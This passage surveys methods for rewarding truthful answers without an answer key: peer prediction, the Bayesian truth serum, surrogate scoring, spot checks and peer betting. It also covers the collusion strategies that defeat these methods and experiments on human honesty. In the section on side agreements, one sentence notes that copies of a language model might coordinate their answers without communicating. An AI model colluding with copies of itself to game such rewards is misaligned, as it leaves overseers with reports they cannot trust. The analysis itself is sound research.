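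Karger and colleagues asked the participants in the COVID-19 study about this in an anonymous survey. Of the 19 who completed it, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, and they estimated the average difference at 15%. Some participants said they had treated their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. Others expected the other team to be biased in a particular direction. So some participants predicted the other team's opinion, even in a small group that the researchers had selected for its skill.

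Karger and colleagues suggest discouraging other kinds of gaming by hiding who is on which team, so that friends cannot coordinate their forecasts. Judges could also rate the reasons people give, which would make it harder to copy a forecast without doing any work.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasts of human extinction are an extreme test, because nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting it. In March 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments on such risks should supplement ordinary accuracy scores by scoring people on how well they predict one another's judgements.

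From June to October that year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, some superforecasters and others experts on the risks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, participants could earn most of the prize money by persuading others, predicting lesser events such as a small pandemic, or guessing what other people would guess, rather than by forecasting extinction.

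*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions by mid-2025. These questions covered topics such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and progress in AI. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The organisers hoped to learn whether people who forecast well in the short term also judge long-term risks well, but these 38 answers can only be used to measure short-term accuracy.

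Superforecasters may have done worse than experts at predicting AI progress. According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, superforecasters gave the AI advances that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. If those figures are right, superforecasters would have been a poor answer key for questions about AI progress.

A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives extra weight to the tournament's low estimates of AI risk, partly because the people who best predicted others' forecasts also gave the lowest estimates. There is some evidence that such people are more accurate on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether this extends to long-range ones. If the people whose forecasts they predicted underestimated AI, they could have scored well simply because they made the same mistake.

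The choice of panel can also change which answer earns the reward. The Longterm Wiki summary reports that the median forecast of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts, and that months of debate barely narrowed the gap. A forecaster would therefore score best by answering about 0.4% if judged against the superforecasters and about 3% if judged against the experts, regardless of what the forecaster believed.

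## The sceptical case: earning the reward without the truth

Without an answer key, the organiser rewards a relationship between respondents' reports, such as agreement or predictability. Sceptics point out that respondents can produce that relationship without telling the truth, often with less work than examining the evidence. The proofs in favour of these rewards mostly show that truthful reporting is one equilibrium, not that respondents will choose it over the others.

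### Everyone gives the same answer

Under peer prediction with the logarithmic score, a panellist who says "no" receives −0.24 if her colleague also says "no". If all the panellists agree to say "no" whatever their evidence, each of them gets that score, whereas a sincere panel averages −0.56. A panellist who switched to "yes" would receive −0.49, so nobody gains by leaving the agreement. To cover $50 of effort, the ministry had to multiply all scores by about 2,650. At that scale, each panellist earns about $840 more when they all say "no" than when they are all sincere, and also saves the $50.

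No payment rule can remove every equilibrium in which panellists ignore their signals. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the intuition. If a panellist's colleagues all ignore their signals, her own signal tells her nothing about what they will report, so she loses nothing by ignoring it too. John Nash's theorem guarantees that, in any finite game, panellists who ignore their signals can settle on reports that none of them wants to change, although they may have to choose their reports at random.

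A designer can still make uninformative answers pay badly. With many similar questions, the designer can pay panellists for agreeing on the same reform and deduct for agreement across different reforms. The payment is then 0 if everyone always says "no" and 0.065 if everyone is sincere. Discouraging uninformative answers is harder with a single question. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proposes the Disagreement Mechanism, in which each panellist gives an answer and a forecast of other people's answers, as in the Bayesian truth serum. The mechanism pays each panellist for agreeing with her colleagues, but pays the panel as a whole for disagreement between people with different answers. Colluders who follow their individual incentive to agree reduce the payment to the group.

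Kong and Schoenebeck measure the disagreement between two forecasts p and q with the Hellinger divergence:

Σ (√p − √q)²

The sum runs over the possible answers. A sincere panellist forecasts 38% "yes" answers after a "yes" signal and 22% after a "no" signal, and the divergence between these forecasts is 0.034. If everyone reported half of their "yes" signals as "no", the correct forecasts would be 19% and 11%, and the divergence would drop to 0.014. If everyone always said "no", it would be zero. More generally, if all panellists distort their answers in the same way, the divergence can fall but never rise.

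Kong and Schoenebeck use this to prove that sincerity pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except those that relabel the answers, for example by swapping "yes" and "no". Equilibria in which people use different strategies may pay slightly more than sincerity, but the gain approaches zero as the panel grows. Schoenebeck and Yu (2021) give a similar guarantee, up to a small error, for panels that answer many questions. It holds whenever different signals lead to different beliefs about other people. Their method can use a machine-learning model that predicts one respondent's signals from everyone else's.

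These results make sincerity more attractive to the panel as a whole, but if everyone already says "no", a panellist still has no reason to be the first to change. Experience might help panellists move towards truthful answers. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* simulated respondents who learn from their past payments and found that every learning algorithm it tried converged to truthful reports.

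### Everyone swaps "yes" and "no"

If every panellist reports the opposite of their signal, they agree exactly as often as before, so both methods based on many questions pay them the same as they would for honest reports. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that every payment rule has this weakness if the organiser knows nothing about the prior, even if respondents also make forecasts.

To see why, imagine two countries in which economists' signals are right 80% of the time. In country A, 10% of labour reforms work, and the economists are sincere. In country B, 90% of reforms work, and the economists report the opposite of their signals. In both countries, 26% of reports are "yes", and two economists both say "yes" about 10% of reforms. The two ministries receive the same reports, so they make the same payments. By the same reasoning, swapping in A pays as much as sincerity in B. If sincerity paid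 more than swapping in both countries, it would follow that

sincerity in A > swapping in A = sincerity in B > swapping in B = sincerity in A

which is impossible.

Kong and Schoenebeck consider such an agreement unnatural and risky, because it requires extreme coordination. If only one panellist swaps her answers, she loses 0.065 on average instead of gaining it. But even this depends on assuming that her signals are usually right. Suppose the ministry knows only that one of her answers goes with a colleague's "yes" 38% of the time and the other 22% of the time. Under that assumption the first answer must mean "yes", but if her signals could also be usually wrong, it might mean "no". *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* proves that no payment rule can then make sincerity strictly best in both cases, however many questions the ministry asks.

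### Surrogate scoring rules

The organiser needs very little outside knowledge to rule out a swap. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) requires only one fact about the prior, whether "yes" is the right answer to more or less than half of the questions, which is enough to tell country A from country B.

Their method treats a colleague's report as an answer key with errors. Let m be the probability that the colleague says "no" when the right answer is "yes", and f the probability of a "yes" when the right answer is "no". Let S₁ and S₀ be the scores that a panellist's forecast would earn if the right answer were "yes" or "no". The ministry gives her

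((1 − f) × S₁ − m × S₀) / (1 − m − f) if the colleague says "yes"

((1 − m) × S₀ − f × S₁) / (1 − m − f) if the colleague says "no"

If the reform worked, the colleague says "yes" with probability 1 − m, and the two scores average S₁. If the reform did not work, they average S₀. On average, the panellist therefore gets the same score as she would from the real answer key.

For example, a forecast of 0.31 has a Brier penalty of 0.479 if the reform worked and 0.095 if it did not. If the colleague is wrong 20% of the time in both cases, the surrogate penalty is 0.607 when the colleague says "yes" and −0.034 when the colleague says "no". For a reform that worked, the average is

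0.8 × 0.607 + 0.2 × (−0.034) ≈ 0.479

A panellist with a "yes" signal has a real belief of 0.31, but she would report 0.38 if she were scored against her colleague's report with the ordinary Brier penalty. The surrogate version of the penalty makes 0.31 her best report again.

The ministry can estimate the error rates from other people's answers about many reforms. It counts how often one panellist says "yes", how often two both do, and how often three all do. With p as the share of reforms that work, these counts give three equations:

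p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = 0.26

p(1 − m)² + (1 − p)f² = 0.10

p(1 − m)³ + (1 − p)f³ = 0.0584

There are two solutions. Either 10% of reforms work and panellists are wrong 20% of the time, or 90% work and panellists are wrong 80% of the time. If the ministry knows that fewer than half of reforms work, it can choose the first.

Panellists then gain nothing by swapping their answers. The ministry would notice that the panel is usually wrong and adjust for this, so it would score each panellist as if against the truth. Her average Brier penalty would be about 0.78 for reversed forecasts, compared with 0.075 for sincere ones. Sincerity is her best strategy whatever her colleagues do, as long as their reports contain some information. If they contain none, the mechanism pays nothing.

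Liu and colleagues collect probabilities and use a random draw to convert each fellow respondent's forecast into a "yes" or "no". An earlier version by Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, also accepts plain yes-or-no answers, like those in this example. Both versions need many questions and respondents.

If the ministry gets its one fact wrong, it will choose the wrong solution and pay panellists most for reversing their beliefs. Liu and colleagues consider the fact easy to obtain in practice. For example, someone may not know what share of a journal's studies would replicate, but still know that it is more than half. But on a contested subject, people may disagree even about that. An economist who thinks most labour reforms work would dispute the starting point of the calculation.

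### A test on 14 datasets

Liu and colleagues tested surrogate scores on 14 datasets of yes-or-no questions with known answers. Seven came from two forecasting projects, mostly about geopolitics, and seven from Prelec and colleagues' experiments at MIT. After filtering, each dataset had between 50 and 122 questions and between 20 and 3,086 respondents. The researchers calculated each respondent's surrogate score without using the answers, then compared it with the score based on the answers.

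The surrogate score's correlation with the real Brier score was above 0.8 in 9 of the 14 datasets. The next-best method, which scores people against an adjusted average of all forecasts, reached that level in at most six, and the determinant method in at most two. Liu and colleagues do not consider this comparison fair, because the other methods were designed for different goals. The surrogate penalty rose by only about 0.79 points on average for each additional point of real Brier penalty, so it was close to the real penalty for accurate forecasters but too low for inaccurate ones.

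The results suggest that an organiser can often identify good forecasters without an answer key. They are weaker evidence about incentives, because the respondents had not been paid by this method and had no reason to game it. The forecasting datasets also used questions that crowds answer well. The majority was right at least 86% of the time, compared with 58% to 76% in the MIT datasets.

### Everyone reports a cheap shared feature

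Suppose the panellists agree to say "yes" about a reform if its name starts with a letter in the first half of the alphabet. If this splits the reforms evenly, two panellists always agree about the same reform and agree about different reforms half the time. Their average payment is

1 − 0.5 = 0.5

or nearly eight times the 0.065 they would get for sincerity. A panellist who looks at her evidence while the others use the alphabet gets 0 on average, because her signal is unrelated to the letter.

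More sophisticated rewards have the same problem. The determinant rises from 0.0324 to 0.25, and the payment depends on its square, so the panellists earn about 60 times as much. Surrogate scoring rules fail too. If the panellists say "yes" only to reforms in a letter range that covers 40% of them, then any one panellist says "yes" 40% of the time, and so do any two together and all three together. The equations then imply that the panellists never make mistakes, and anyone who reports the letter-based answer with certainty gets a perfect score.

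Liu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that people's signals are independent given the true answer. They say that if respondents can use side information to coordinate, no mechanism can elicit truthful predictions without access to the ground truth.

Gao and colleagues consider this a realistic threat, because people rarely have only one piece of information about a question. A student who grades essays can see their length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance, and a restaurant reviewer can judge the decor without eating there. Respondents can use such features to coordinate their answers even if the features are unrelated to quality.

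The proof concerns payment rules that work without knowledge of how signals are distributed. Suppose students agree about the length of essays in exactly the same pattern as they agree about quality. A rule based only on the reports must then pay the same for both. Reading carefully takes effort and checking the length does not, so every student is better off if they all report length. So for any such rule, there are situations in which everyone prefers an equilibrium without careful reading.

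### Spot checks

Gao and colleagues propose having trusted evaluators, such as teaching assistants, grade a random sample of the essays. The organiser could pay students for agreeing with the trusted grade on those essays and use peer prediction for the rest. Alternatively, it could pay a fixed amount for each unchecked essay, so that students' reports never affect one another's pay.

Surprisingly, the fixed amount never needs more checks than peer prediction under the conditions they study. Suppose that moderators judge posts, of which 10% break the rules, and that both moderators and a trusted reviewer are right 80% of the time. A sincere moderator earns 0.065 points on average for a checked post, and one who reports a shared irrelevant feature earns 0. If careful reading costs the equivalent of 0.01 points, the two schemes compare as follows:

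| Payment for unchecked posts | Share of posts to check | What the checks achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed amount | About 15% | Each moderator does best to be sincere, whatever the others do |
| Agreement on the same post minus agreement across posts | About 89% | Moderators earn more when all are sincere than when all report the feature |

With a fixed amount, the checks only have to make up for the effort of reading, but with peer prediction they also have to outweigh the 0.5 points moderators can earn from each other on unchecked posts. The platform could reduce both percentages by increasing the reward for checked posts.

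Gao and colleagues prove that peer prediction can't reduce the number of checks needed if there is an equilibrium in which everyone reports a low-effort signal, and that equilibrium pays everyone more than sincere reporting when there are no checks and effort is disregarded. They show that every suitable method they knew of in 2016 meets this condition if the low-effort signal is equally likely to suggest each answer. For methods that also collect forecasts, the proof requires a symmetric scoring rule.

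The organiser could also use checks in layers. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues in which teachers check a few students at the top of a tree, and each lower layer is scored against the layer above. The top layer has a reason to be sincere, which gives the next layer a reason, and so on down the tree. Sincerity is then the only equilibrium, provided students know which layer they are in.

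The trusted evaluators don't have to be infallible, but their errors must be unbiased. For the labour reform, the ministry could hire a few economists whose sincerity it trusts and score the others against their answers. This would encourage the panel to examine its evidence, but would not reveal whether the reform worked. If the trusted economists shared a bias, the ministry would be paying the panellists to reproduce it.

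### Side agreements within a group

A few panellists can profit from an agreement even if everyone else is sincere. Suppose two members of a panel of 21 agree that one will examine the evidence and the other will copy her answers. When the ministry happens to score them against each other, they always agree about the same reform. They agree across different reforms with probability 0.615, so they earn 0.385 on average. Against any of the other 19 panellists, both still earn the usual 0.065, because the copied answers are as accurate as the originals. With reference respondents drawn at random, each expects

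(1 × 0.385 + 19 × 0.065) / 20 ≈ 0.081

instead of 0.065, and the copier does no work. If the entire panel copied one economist, everyone would earn 0.385, and the ministry would receive 21 reports containing only one signal. Copies of the same language model might coordinate in a similar way without communicating at all.

With enough questions, the ministry would notice that the two panellists always agree, whereas sincere pairs agree only 68% of the time. But two sincere economists who relied on the same survey would look just as suspicious. The ministry could avoid scoring people against colleagues they might know. The copier would then earn no more than a sincere panellist, but would still save the effort of working out an answer. Spot checks wouldn't remove that advantage, because the copied answers are as good as anyone's.

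To discourage copying, the ministry must pay only for information that nobody else has provided. A self-resolving prediction market does this, since a forecaster who adds no evidence has no reason to move the forecast and earns nothing. However, the final forecaster receives a flat fee, so she could report whatever figure benefits a friend and still be paid the same. This is hard to plan because the market closes at a random time, and nobody knows in advance who will be last. Still, the proof by Srinivasan and colleagues covers only individuals and does not rule out gains for a group.

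### Panellists who start from different priors

Some respondents have a reason to lie even if they never coordinate. One panellist might start from a prior of 10% and get a "yes" signal, while another starts from 64% and gets a "no" signal. Both then put the probability that the reform worked at 0.31 and the probability that a colleague will say "yes" at 0.385. The same report is therefore best for both, although "yes" is the truthful answer only for the first.

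*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* restates a general condition for single questions that Rafael Frongillo and Jens Witkowski published in 2017. For yes-or-no answers, every workable rule amounts to a cutoff on the probability a panellist gives to a "yes" from her colleague, like the 0.30 in the ministry's peer prediction payments. The ministry can find a suitable cutoff only if every panellist with a "yes" signal gives a colleague's "yes" a higher probability than any panellist with a "no" signal does.

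A "yes" signal that is right 80% of the time multiplies a panellist's odds by four, and a "no" signal divides them by four. The ministry can therefore tolerate priors whose odds differ by a factor of less than 16, such as priors ranging from 10% to just under 64%. If signals were right only 55% of the time, the limit would be a factor of about 1.5, and priors could range only from 10% to about 14%. Rewards for a single question are least reliable when the evidence is weak and people start from very different views, as they often do on contested questions.

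The cutoff can move when there are many similar questions. If panellists are paid for agreement on the same reform minus agreement across reforms, the cutoff is the overall frequency of "yes" answers. The panellist with a 10% prior expects this frequency to be 26%. Her expectation of 38.5% for this reform is above that cutoff, so she says "yes". The panellist with a 64% prior expects an overall frequency of 58%, so she says "no". Both answer sincerely, although they hold the same beliefs about this reform.

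Goran Radanovic and Boi Faltings designed a 2015 mechanism for people with private beliefs, which Gao and colleagues describe. When a panellist answers "yes" about a reform, the organiser finds other reforms that someone else answered "yes" to, and uses second opinions on those reforms to predict a colleague's answer about this one. A panellist with a "yes" signal expects a reward of 0.763 for a sincere answer and 0.735 for a false one. The organiser doesn't need to know anyone's prior, because the prediction comes from actual reports. But this mechanism is also vulnerable to shared features that take little effort to observe, and would give a reward of 1 if everyone based their answers on the alphabet.

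These remedies work only if respondents regard the questions as alike. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) gives the example of a map service that asks whether a restaurant is noisy, has wheelchair access or serves wine. People may expect very different answers to each, so the frequency of "yes" for one is a poor guide to the frequency for another. The paper proposes a mechanism for such cases. A ministry would need something similar if it wanted to combine questions about labour reforms with questions about tax cuts.

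### What even many questions cannot elicit

*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* also gives an exact condition for when rules that score each question separately can reward truthful answers. For any given frequency of colleagues' answers, the beliefs that go with different reports must fall into separate regions. No such rule works if the same belief can go with two different sincere reports at the same frequency. The boundaries between regions may change with the frequency, but only in ways that a payment based on a fixed number of questions can reproduce.

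This limits what an organiser can ask. With an answer key, the ministry could pay an economist for her best estimate of the number of jobs a reform created. Suppose it has no answer key, only two economists whose signals are independent given the true number, and it is even slightly unsure how reliable those signals are. Then no rule that scores questions separately can elicit just the average of each economist's probability distribution. The ministry must ask for the full distributions, or for something equivalent.

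Asking for full probabilities can work if the prior is known. Kong and Schoenebeck proposed a rule for this in 2018. For a yes-or-no question with prior p, two panellists who report q and r each receive

ln [qr/p + (1 − q)(1 − r)/(1 − p)]

*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* proves that this approach solves every case that any mechanism could solve under the same assumptions. One of those assumptions is that signals are independent, so the approach offers no protection against a shared letter or a copied survey.

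The table lists one weakness of each method and a possible repair:

| Mechanism | Assumption | Attack | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer prediction with the logarithmic score | Colleagues are sincere | Everyone says "no" and gets −0.24 instead of −0.56 | A reward that pays least for uninformative answers |
| Agreement on the same question minus agreement across questions; determinant method | Respondents do not swap labels together | Everyone swaps "yes" and "no" for the same pay | Surrogate scoring rules and one fact about the prior |
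| Surrogate scoring rules | Signals are independent given the true answer | Everyone reports a question's first letter | Spot checks by trusted evaluators |
| Spot checks with a fixed amount for unchecked answers | Respondents examine the evidence separately | One person examines it and the others copy | Payment only for new information |
| Bayesian truth serum; peer prediction on a single question | Common prior | Respondents with unusual priors gain by lying | Many similar questions |

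## Do people answer truthfully under these rewards?

Whether people choose the truthful equilibrium depends on what they understand about the reward, how much they trust the organiser and what they expect others to do. To measure honesty, researchers mostly ask questions whose answers they know, or can predict for a large group, and do not use those answers to calculate the payments.

### Claiming to recognise things that do not exist

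In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people whether they recognised names, brands and technical terms. A third of the items were invented, so anyone who claimed to recognise one of those was lying or mistaken. Respondents also estimated how many others would claim to recognise each item, so the researchers could calculate truth serum scores.

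In the first experiment, 133 participants in university laboratories said which of 72 items they recognised. The researchers told some of them that an MIT professor had invented a scoring method that rewards honesty, and that the top third of scorers would receive $25 each. The others had a one-in-three chance of $25 whatever they answered. Some participants in each condition also earned 10 cents for every item they said they recognised, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. In the second experiment, 117 students answered 60 questions online. The groups scored by this method earned $1.50 per point and saw the payments after each answer, and the bonus for claiming to recognise an item rose to 25 cents.

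| Reward | Invented items "recognised", first experiment | Invented items "recognised", second experiment | Real items recognised, first experiment | Real items recognised, second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither incentive | 20% | 24% | 58% | 58% |
| Bonus for each item claimed | 42% | 55% | 71% | 77% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% | 57% | 54% |
| Truth serum and bonus | 14% | 16% | 57% | 56% |

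The serum almost cancelled the temptation to exaggerate. It had little effect on answers about the real items, so respondents had not simply become reluctant to say "yes". In the first experiment, the serum groups also spent about a minute longer on the survey, which suggests that they took more care.

In the serum group of the second experiment, 54% still claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction" and 43% the invented film "Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy", probably because both resemble real things. These false answers may well have been sincere. Weaver and Prelec also mistakenly list "capacitance", a real term in physics, as invented.

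The scores in the first experiment also show how much the serum depends on other people's honesty. In the group with the serum alone, claiming to recognise an invented item scored −0.99 on average, while denying it scored 0.34. Weaver and Prelec then calculated the scores for the group that had received only the bonus for each item. False claims would have scored 0.23 and honest denials 0.08, so paying this group by the serum's formula would have rewarded lying. These participants exaggerated more than they expected each other to, which made false claims surprisingly common.

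In another experiment, 70 people could earn 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognise. Those who had signed an oath to tell the truth still claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% in the serum group.

Weaver and Prelec also tried a question where no individual's answer could be checked. They asked 114 people online to vote on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US arts-funding agency. In favour were 44% of voters when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical. Telling people in a hypothetical vote that a "Truth Score" would determine part of their pay lowered the figure to 47%, or 50% if they had practised with the scores beforehand. The binding vote provides a benchmark for the group, though it does not show which individuals were insincere.

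The groups averaged fewer than 30 people, so the serum could have looked more effective than it was. Barrage and Lee had run similar votes among students in 2010. According to Lehmann, 40% voted for a real donation, 81% for a hypothetical one and 66% for a hypothetical one with the serum. The serum worked no better than warning people that hypothetical donors tend to overstate their generosity, and it affected only women and people with no experience of such studies.

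### The formula or the announcement

In most of these experiments, the researchers told participants that honest answers earn more but didn't explain the serum's formula. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method" and argues that it tests only whether people believe the claim. An organiser who made the same claim and then paid at random might get the same result.

The claim itself is also questionable because, unlike a proper score, the serum rewards honesty only if others are honest too and the assumptions about their priors hold. No organiser can guarantee these conditions in advance, and Lehmann worries that respondents who discover this will stop trusting researchers.

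Weaver and Prelec tested the payments without the announcement on 27 people. The instructions did not mention honesty or explain the payments, but participants saw what each answer had earned. Over the whole survey, participants claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% in the second experiment's control group and 13% in its serum group. They improved with practice. In the last quarter of the survey they made fewer false claims than either comparison group, although only the difference from the control group was statistically significant.

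Lehmann considers this weak evidence that the serum itself works, and the experiment's design weakens it further. The comparison groups came from an earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to instructions. The researchers also fixed the payments at those from the earlier serum group, whose members were mostly honest. The 27 participants could learn that "yes" was expensive for unfamiliar items, but their own answers did not change the payment for any answer, so they never had to find the truthful equilibrium together.

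Frank, Cebrian and colleagues compared the announcement alone with visible scores in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017). They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first of three experiments, 3,854 workers tossed a coin five times in private and earned a cent for each "heads" they reported. Honest workers would have reported about 50% tails, but the control group reported 43%. The other workers reported 47% after reading that an algorithm from MIT researchers would measure their truthfulness and that the top third would receive 50 cents. The announcement therefore removed about four of the seven percentage points of exaggeration.

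The serum's formula can hardly explain this improvement. One person's coin toss gives no information about anyone else's, and Zhang and Chen proved that no payment rule can reward truthful answers in that case. Frank and colleagues reply that workers who reported more heads also predicted more heads from others, as the serum requires, but that could be because people who cheat expect others to cheat.

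The second experiment asked workers to report dice rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. Frank and colleagues assigned 1,050 workers to a control group, 1,010 to the announcement alone and 947 to the announcement plus a display of the current score next to each possible answer. Both serum groups reported more honestly than the control group. The group that saw the scores came closest to an honest distribution, but its difference from the announcement-only group was not statistically significant.

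In the third experiment, 1,904 workers chose their own payment, from 10 cents to $1, for answering 20 questions about US state capitals. Fewer workers in the serum groups asked for the full dollar. Displaying the scores also produced a new cluster of requests for 80 cents, which Frank and colleagues interpret as coming from workers whose real price was 80 cents. Those workers may instead have chosen an answer with a high score on the screen. Nobody knows what payment each worker would have accepted, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

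Other trials of the announcement give mixed results. In a survey Lehmann describes, the announcement made no difference to answers about health, well-being and language skills, but slightly fewer people left an answer unchanged when the researchers had preselected it. In a study of seven philosophical questions, which have no agreed answers, the announcement changed responses to four. The study could not show that these responses had become more sincere, and a follow-up with different questions found no effect. Lehmann concludes that the announcement improves accuracy slightly but robustly, and that there is much less evidence for the rewards themselves.

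### Psychologists report their own misconduct

Researchers have also used the serum to ask about sensitive facts that only the respondent knows. Lehmann discusses a survey of US academic psychologists about questionable research practices, such as dropping results that did not support a hypothesis. The researchers emailed 5,964 psychologists, and 2,155 responded. Responses were anonymous, so the researchers could not pay individuals according to their scores. They told one group that more truthful answers would increase a donation to a charity of the respondent's choice, and linked to Prelec's article on the serum. They promised the control group a donation that did not depend on the answers.

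| Practice | Admitted in the control group | Admitted in the serum group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not reporting all outcome measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Not reporting all experimental conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Stopping data collection early after finding the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected result | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Of the ten practices in the survey, only early stopping and claiming to have predicted a result still showed statistically significant differences after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The increase tended to be larger for practices that respondents considered harder to defend, where one would expect the most false denials. This supports the view that the serum encouraged honesty, but the correlation depended partly on the figures for falsified data, which few respondents admitted.

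More admissions do not necessarily mean more honest answers, but psychologists had little reason to invent misconduct. A greater worry is that the serum's assumptions did not hold, as Lehmann notes. The researchers also expected some respondents to lie, since they asked what share of the psychologists who had used each practice would admit it.

Suppose that half of all psychologists have used a practice, 35% admit it, and everyone forecasts 50% because they are thinking of how many have used it. Someone who admits it would receive ln(0.35/0.50), or −0.36, and someone who denies it would receive ln(0.65/0.50), or 0.26, so the serum would reward denial. To avoid this, respondents would have to forecast how many people will admit to the practice instead of how many have used it.

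The wording of the question may also matter more than the reward. The serum raised admissions of failing to report all outcome measures by three percentage points. A later German survey, which worded the questions and defined prevalence differently, put the figure for this practice below 10%. An Italian survey found 47.9%, and there is no known true rate to show which is closest.

### Learning to agree

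The clearest evidence against peer prediction comes from a Halloween game in *Trick or Treat* (2014). Gao, Mao and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to imagine they were children visiting one of two types of house, which gave out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Each player privately received one sweet and reported its kind to a clown, who paid them according to their own report and those of the other players.

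The game met the conditions of the theory unusually well. Everyone knew how likely each type of house was and what mixture of sweets it gave out, so the players did share a common prior. The instructions said that players could claim to have either sweet and that the clown could not check. Participants had to pass a quiz before playing, and an on-screen table listed every possible payment.

Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds under one of four payment rules. Players couldn't talk but could see a summary of earlier reports. Another 411 people played alone for 20 rounds without peer prediction, and Lehmann reports that they received a fixed payment. The researchers analysed 413 group games and inferred each player's strategy from their sequence of actions, using a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for estimating states that can't be observed directly.

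Under an example payment rule from Gao and colleagues, players would average $0.91 per round by answering sincerely, $1.20 if they all always claimed one kind of sweet, and $1.50 if they all always claimed the other. When uninformative answers paid more than sincere ones, most players learned to coordinate on them.

Gao and colleagues also tested payment rules meant to remove this temptation. With four players, a rule can pay a player most for agreeing with exactly two of the other three. In one example, players who all give the same answer earn $0.15 each per round, while truthful players average $0.50. Under another rule, a player always earns more by giving a different answer when the others all agree. These rules discouraged players from all giving the same answer, but did not make them truthful. By contrast, most of those who played without peer prediction were consistently truthful,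 even though they gained nothing by it.

Lehmann points out that players could coordinate easily because the game had only two answers and many rounds to practise in. An organiser can avoid this by asking each person only once or by hiding other people's reports. Telling the truth also took no effort, since players only had to look at their sweet. A flat fee would probably do worse when respondents have to read a long essay or analyse data first. The results are still strong evidence against using peer prediction for easy, repeated questions, where people are often honest without a reward.

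Evidence from peer grading is more favourable but more limited. Lehmann describes two trials of the peer truth serum, a reward designed by Radanovic and colleagues that uses answers to many questions. One trial covered grading in a real class, and the other covered self-reports by online workers. Both found small but significant improvements in data quality. The researchers had explained the reward's basic features to participants, but it is unclear how well participants understood it.

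Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, used far more data, with three million assessments from online courses on edX. They simulated several rewards to see how much scores would vary, how strongly each reward would encourage effort and what would happen if students coordinated on uninformative features. Such simulations can identify rewards that would be too erratic to use. But the students, like the forecasters in Liu and colleagues' datasets, had not answered under these rewards, so the data can't show how they would have responded.

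### Rewards that people can understand

If the announcement is the main reason people answer truthfully, researchers could replace it with a reward simple enough to explain in full. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) propose such a reward for yes-or-no questions in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*. The organiser states the expected share of "yes" answers. Answering "yes" is then a bet that the actual share will be higher, and answering "no" is a bet that it will be lower.

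For the labour reform, the ministry would announce 26%. A panellist with a "yes" signal expects 38.5% of her colleagues to say "yes", so on a stake of $1 she expects to gain 12.5 cents by saying "yes" herself. With a "no" signal, she expects 21.6% to say "yes", so she expects to gain about 4 cents by saying "no". If she doesn't look at her evidence, she expects to gain nothing. Examining it is worth about 6.5 cents on average, so the stake would have to be about $770 to cover $50 of effort. If everyone gives the same answer, the ministry cancels all bets and nobody earns anything.

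The method still requires everyone to share the same expectation about the "yes" answers, though not the entire prior. A panellist who thinks the announced 26% is much too low will bet on "yes" whatever her evidence.

In the first of two experiments by Baillon and colleagues, participants could complete a tedious task to receive a private clue before answering, or skip it and guess. According to Lehmann, who describes an earlier version, participants had to identify which of two boxes of coloured marbles was correct, and the clue was a marble drawn from that box. Rewarding correct answers raised the share who did the task by about 23 percentage points compared with a flat fee. Peer betting raised it by nearly two-thirds as much, without using the correct answer.

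This is better evidence about the reward itself than the serum experiments, because Baillon and colleagues explained the payments completely. Lehmann adds that participants got no hint that truthfulness was the best strategy. Those who did the task also guessed the box more accurately. But participants knew the total number of marbles of each colour and faced a symmetrical choice, so their priors could not differ much.

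In the second experiment, the answers could not be checked. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Baillon and colleagues asked people about breaches of health guidelines, such as whether they had stood less than six feet from someone in a queue the day before. The announced expectation was the previous week's rate of breaches. More people admitted breaches under peer betting than for a flat fee, and a further test showed that mentioning the previous week's rate did not by itself explain the difference. The result fits the theory if people usually hide breaches or don't make the effort to remember them. However, someone who had not broken a guideline could also have bet on "yes" because they thought compliance was getting worse.

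Explaining a reward in detail can also make people's reports less accurate, as Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson reported in 2022 for a scoring rule based on known outcomes. Honesty was people's best strategy in theory, but many did not report honestly once they saw the details. Baillon and colleagues cite this work to support simple rewards, which may be incentive compatible in practice as well as in theory.

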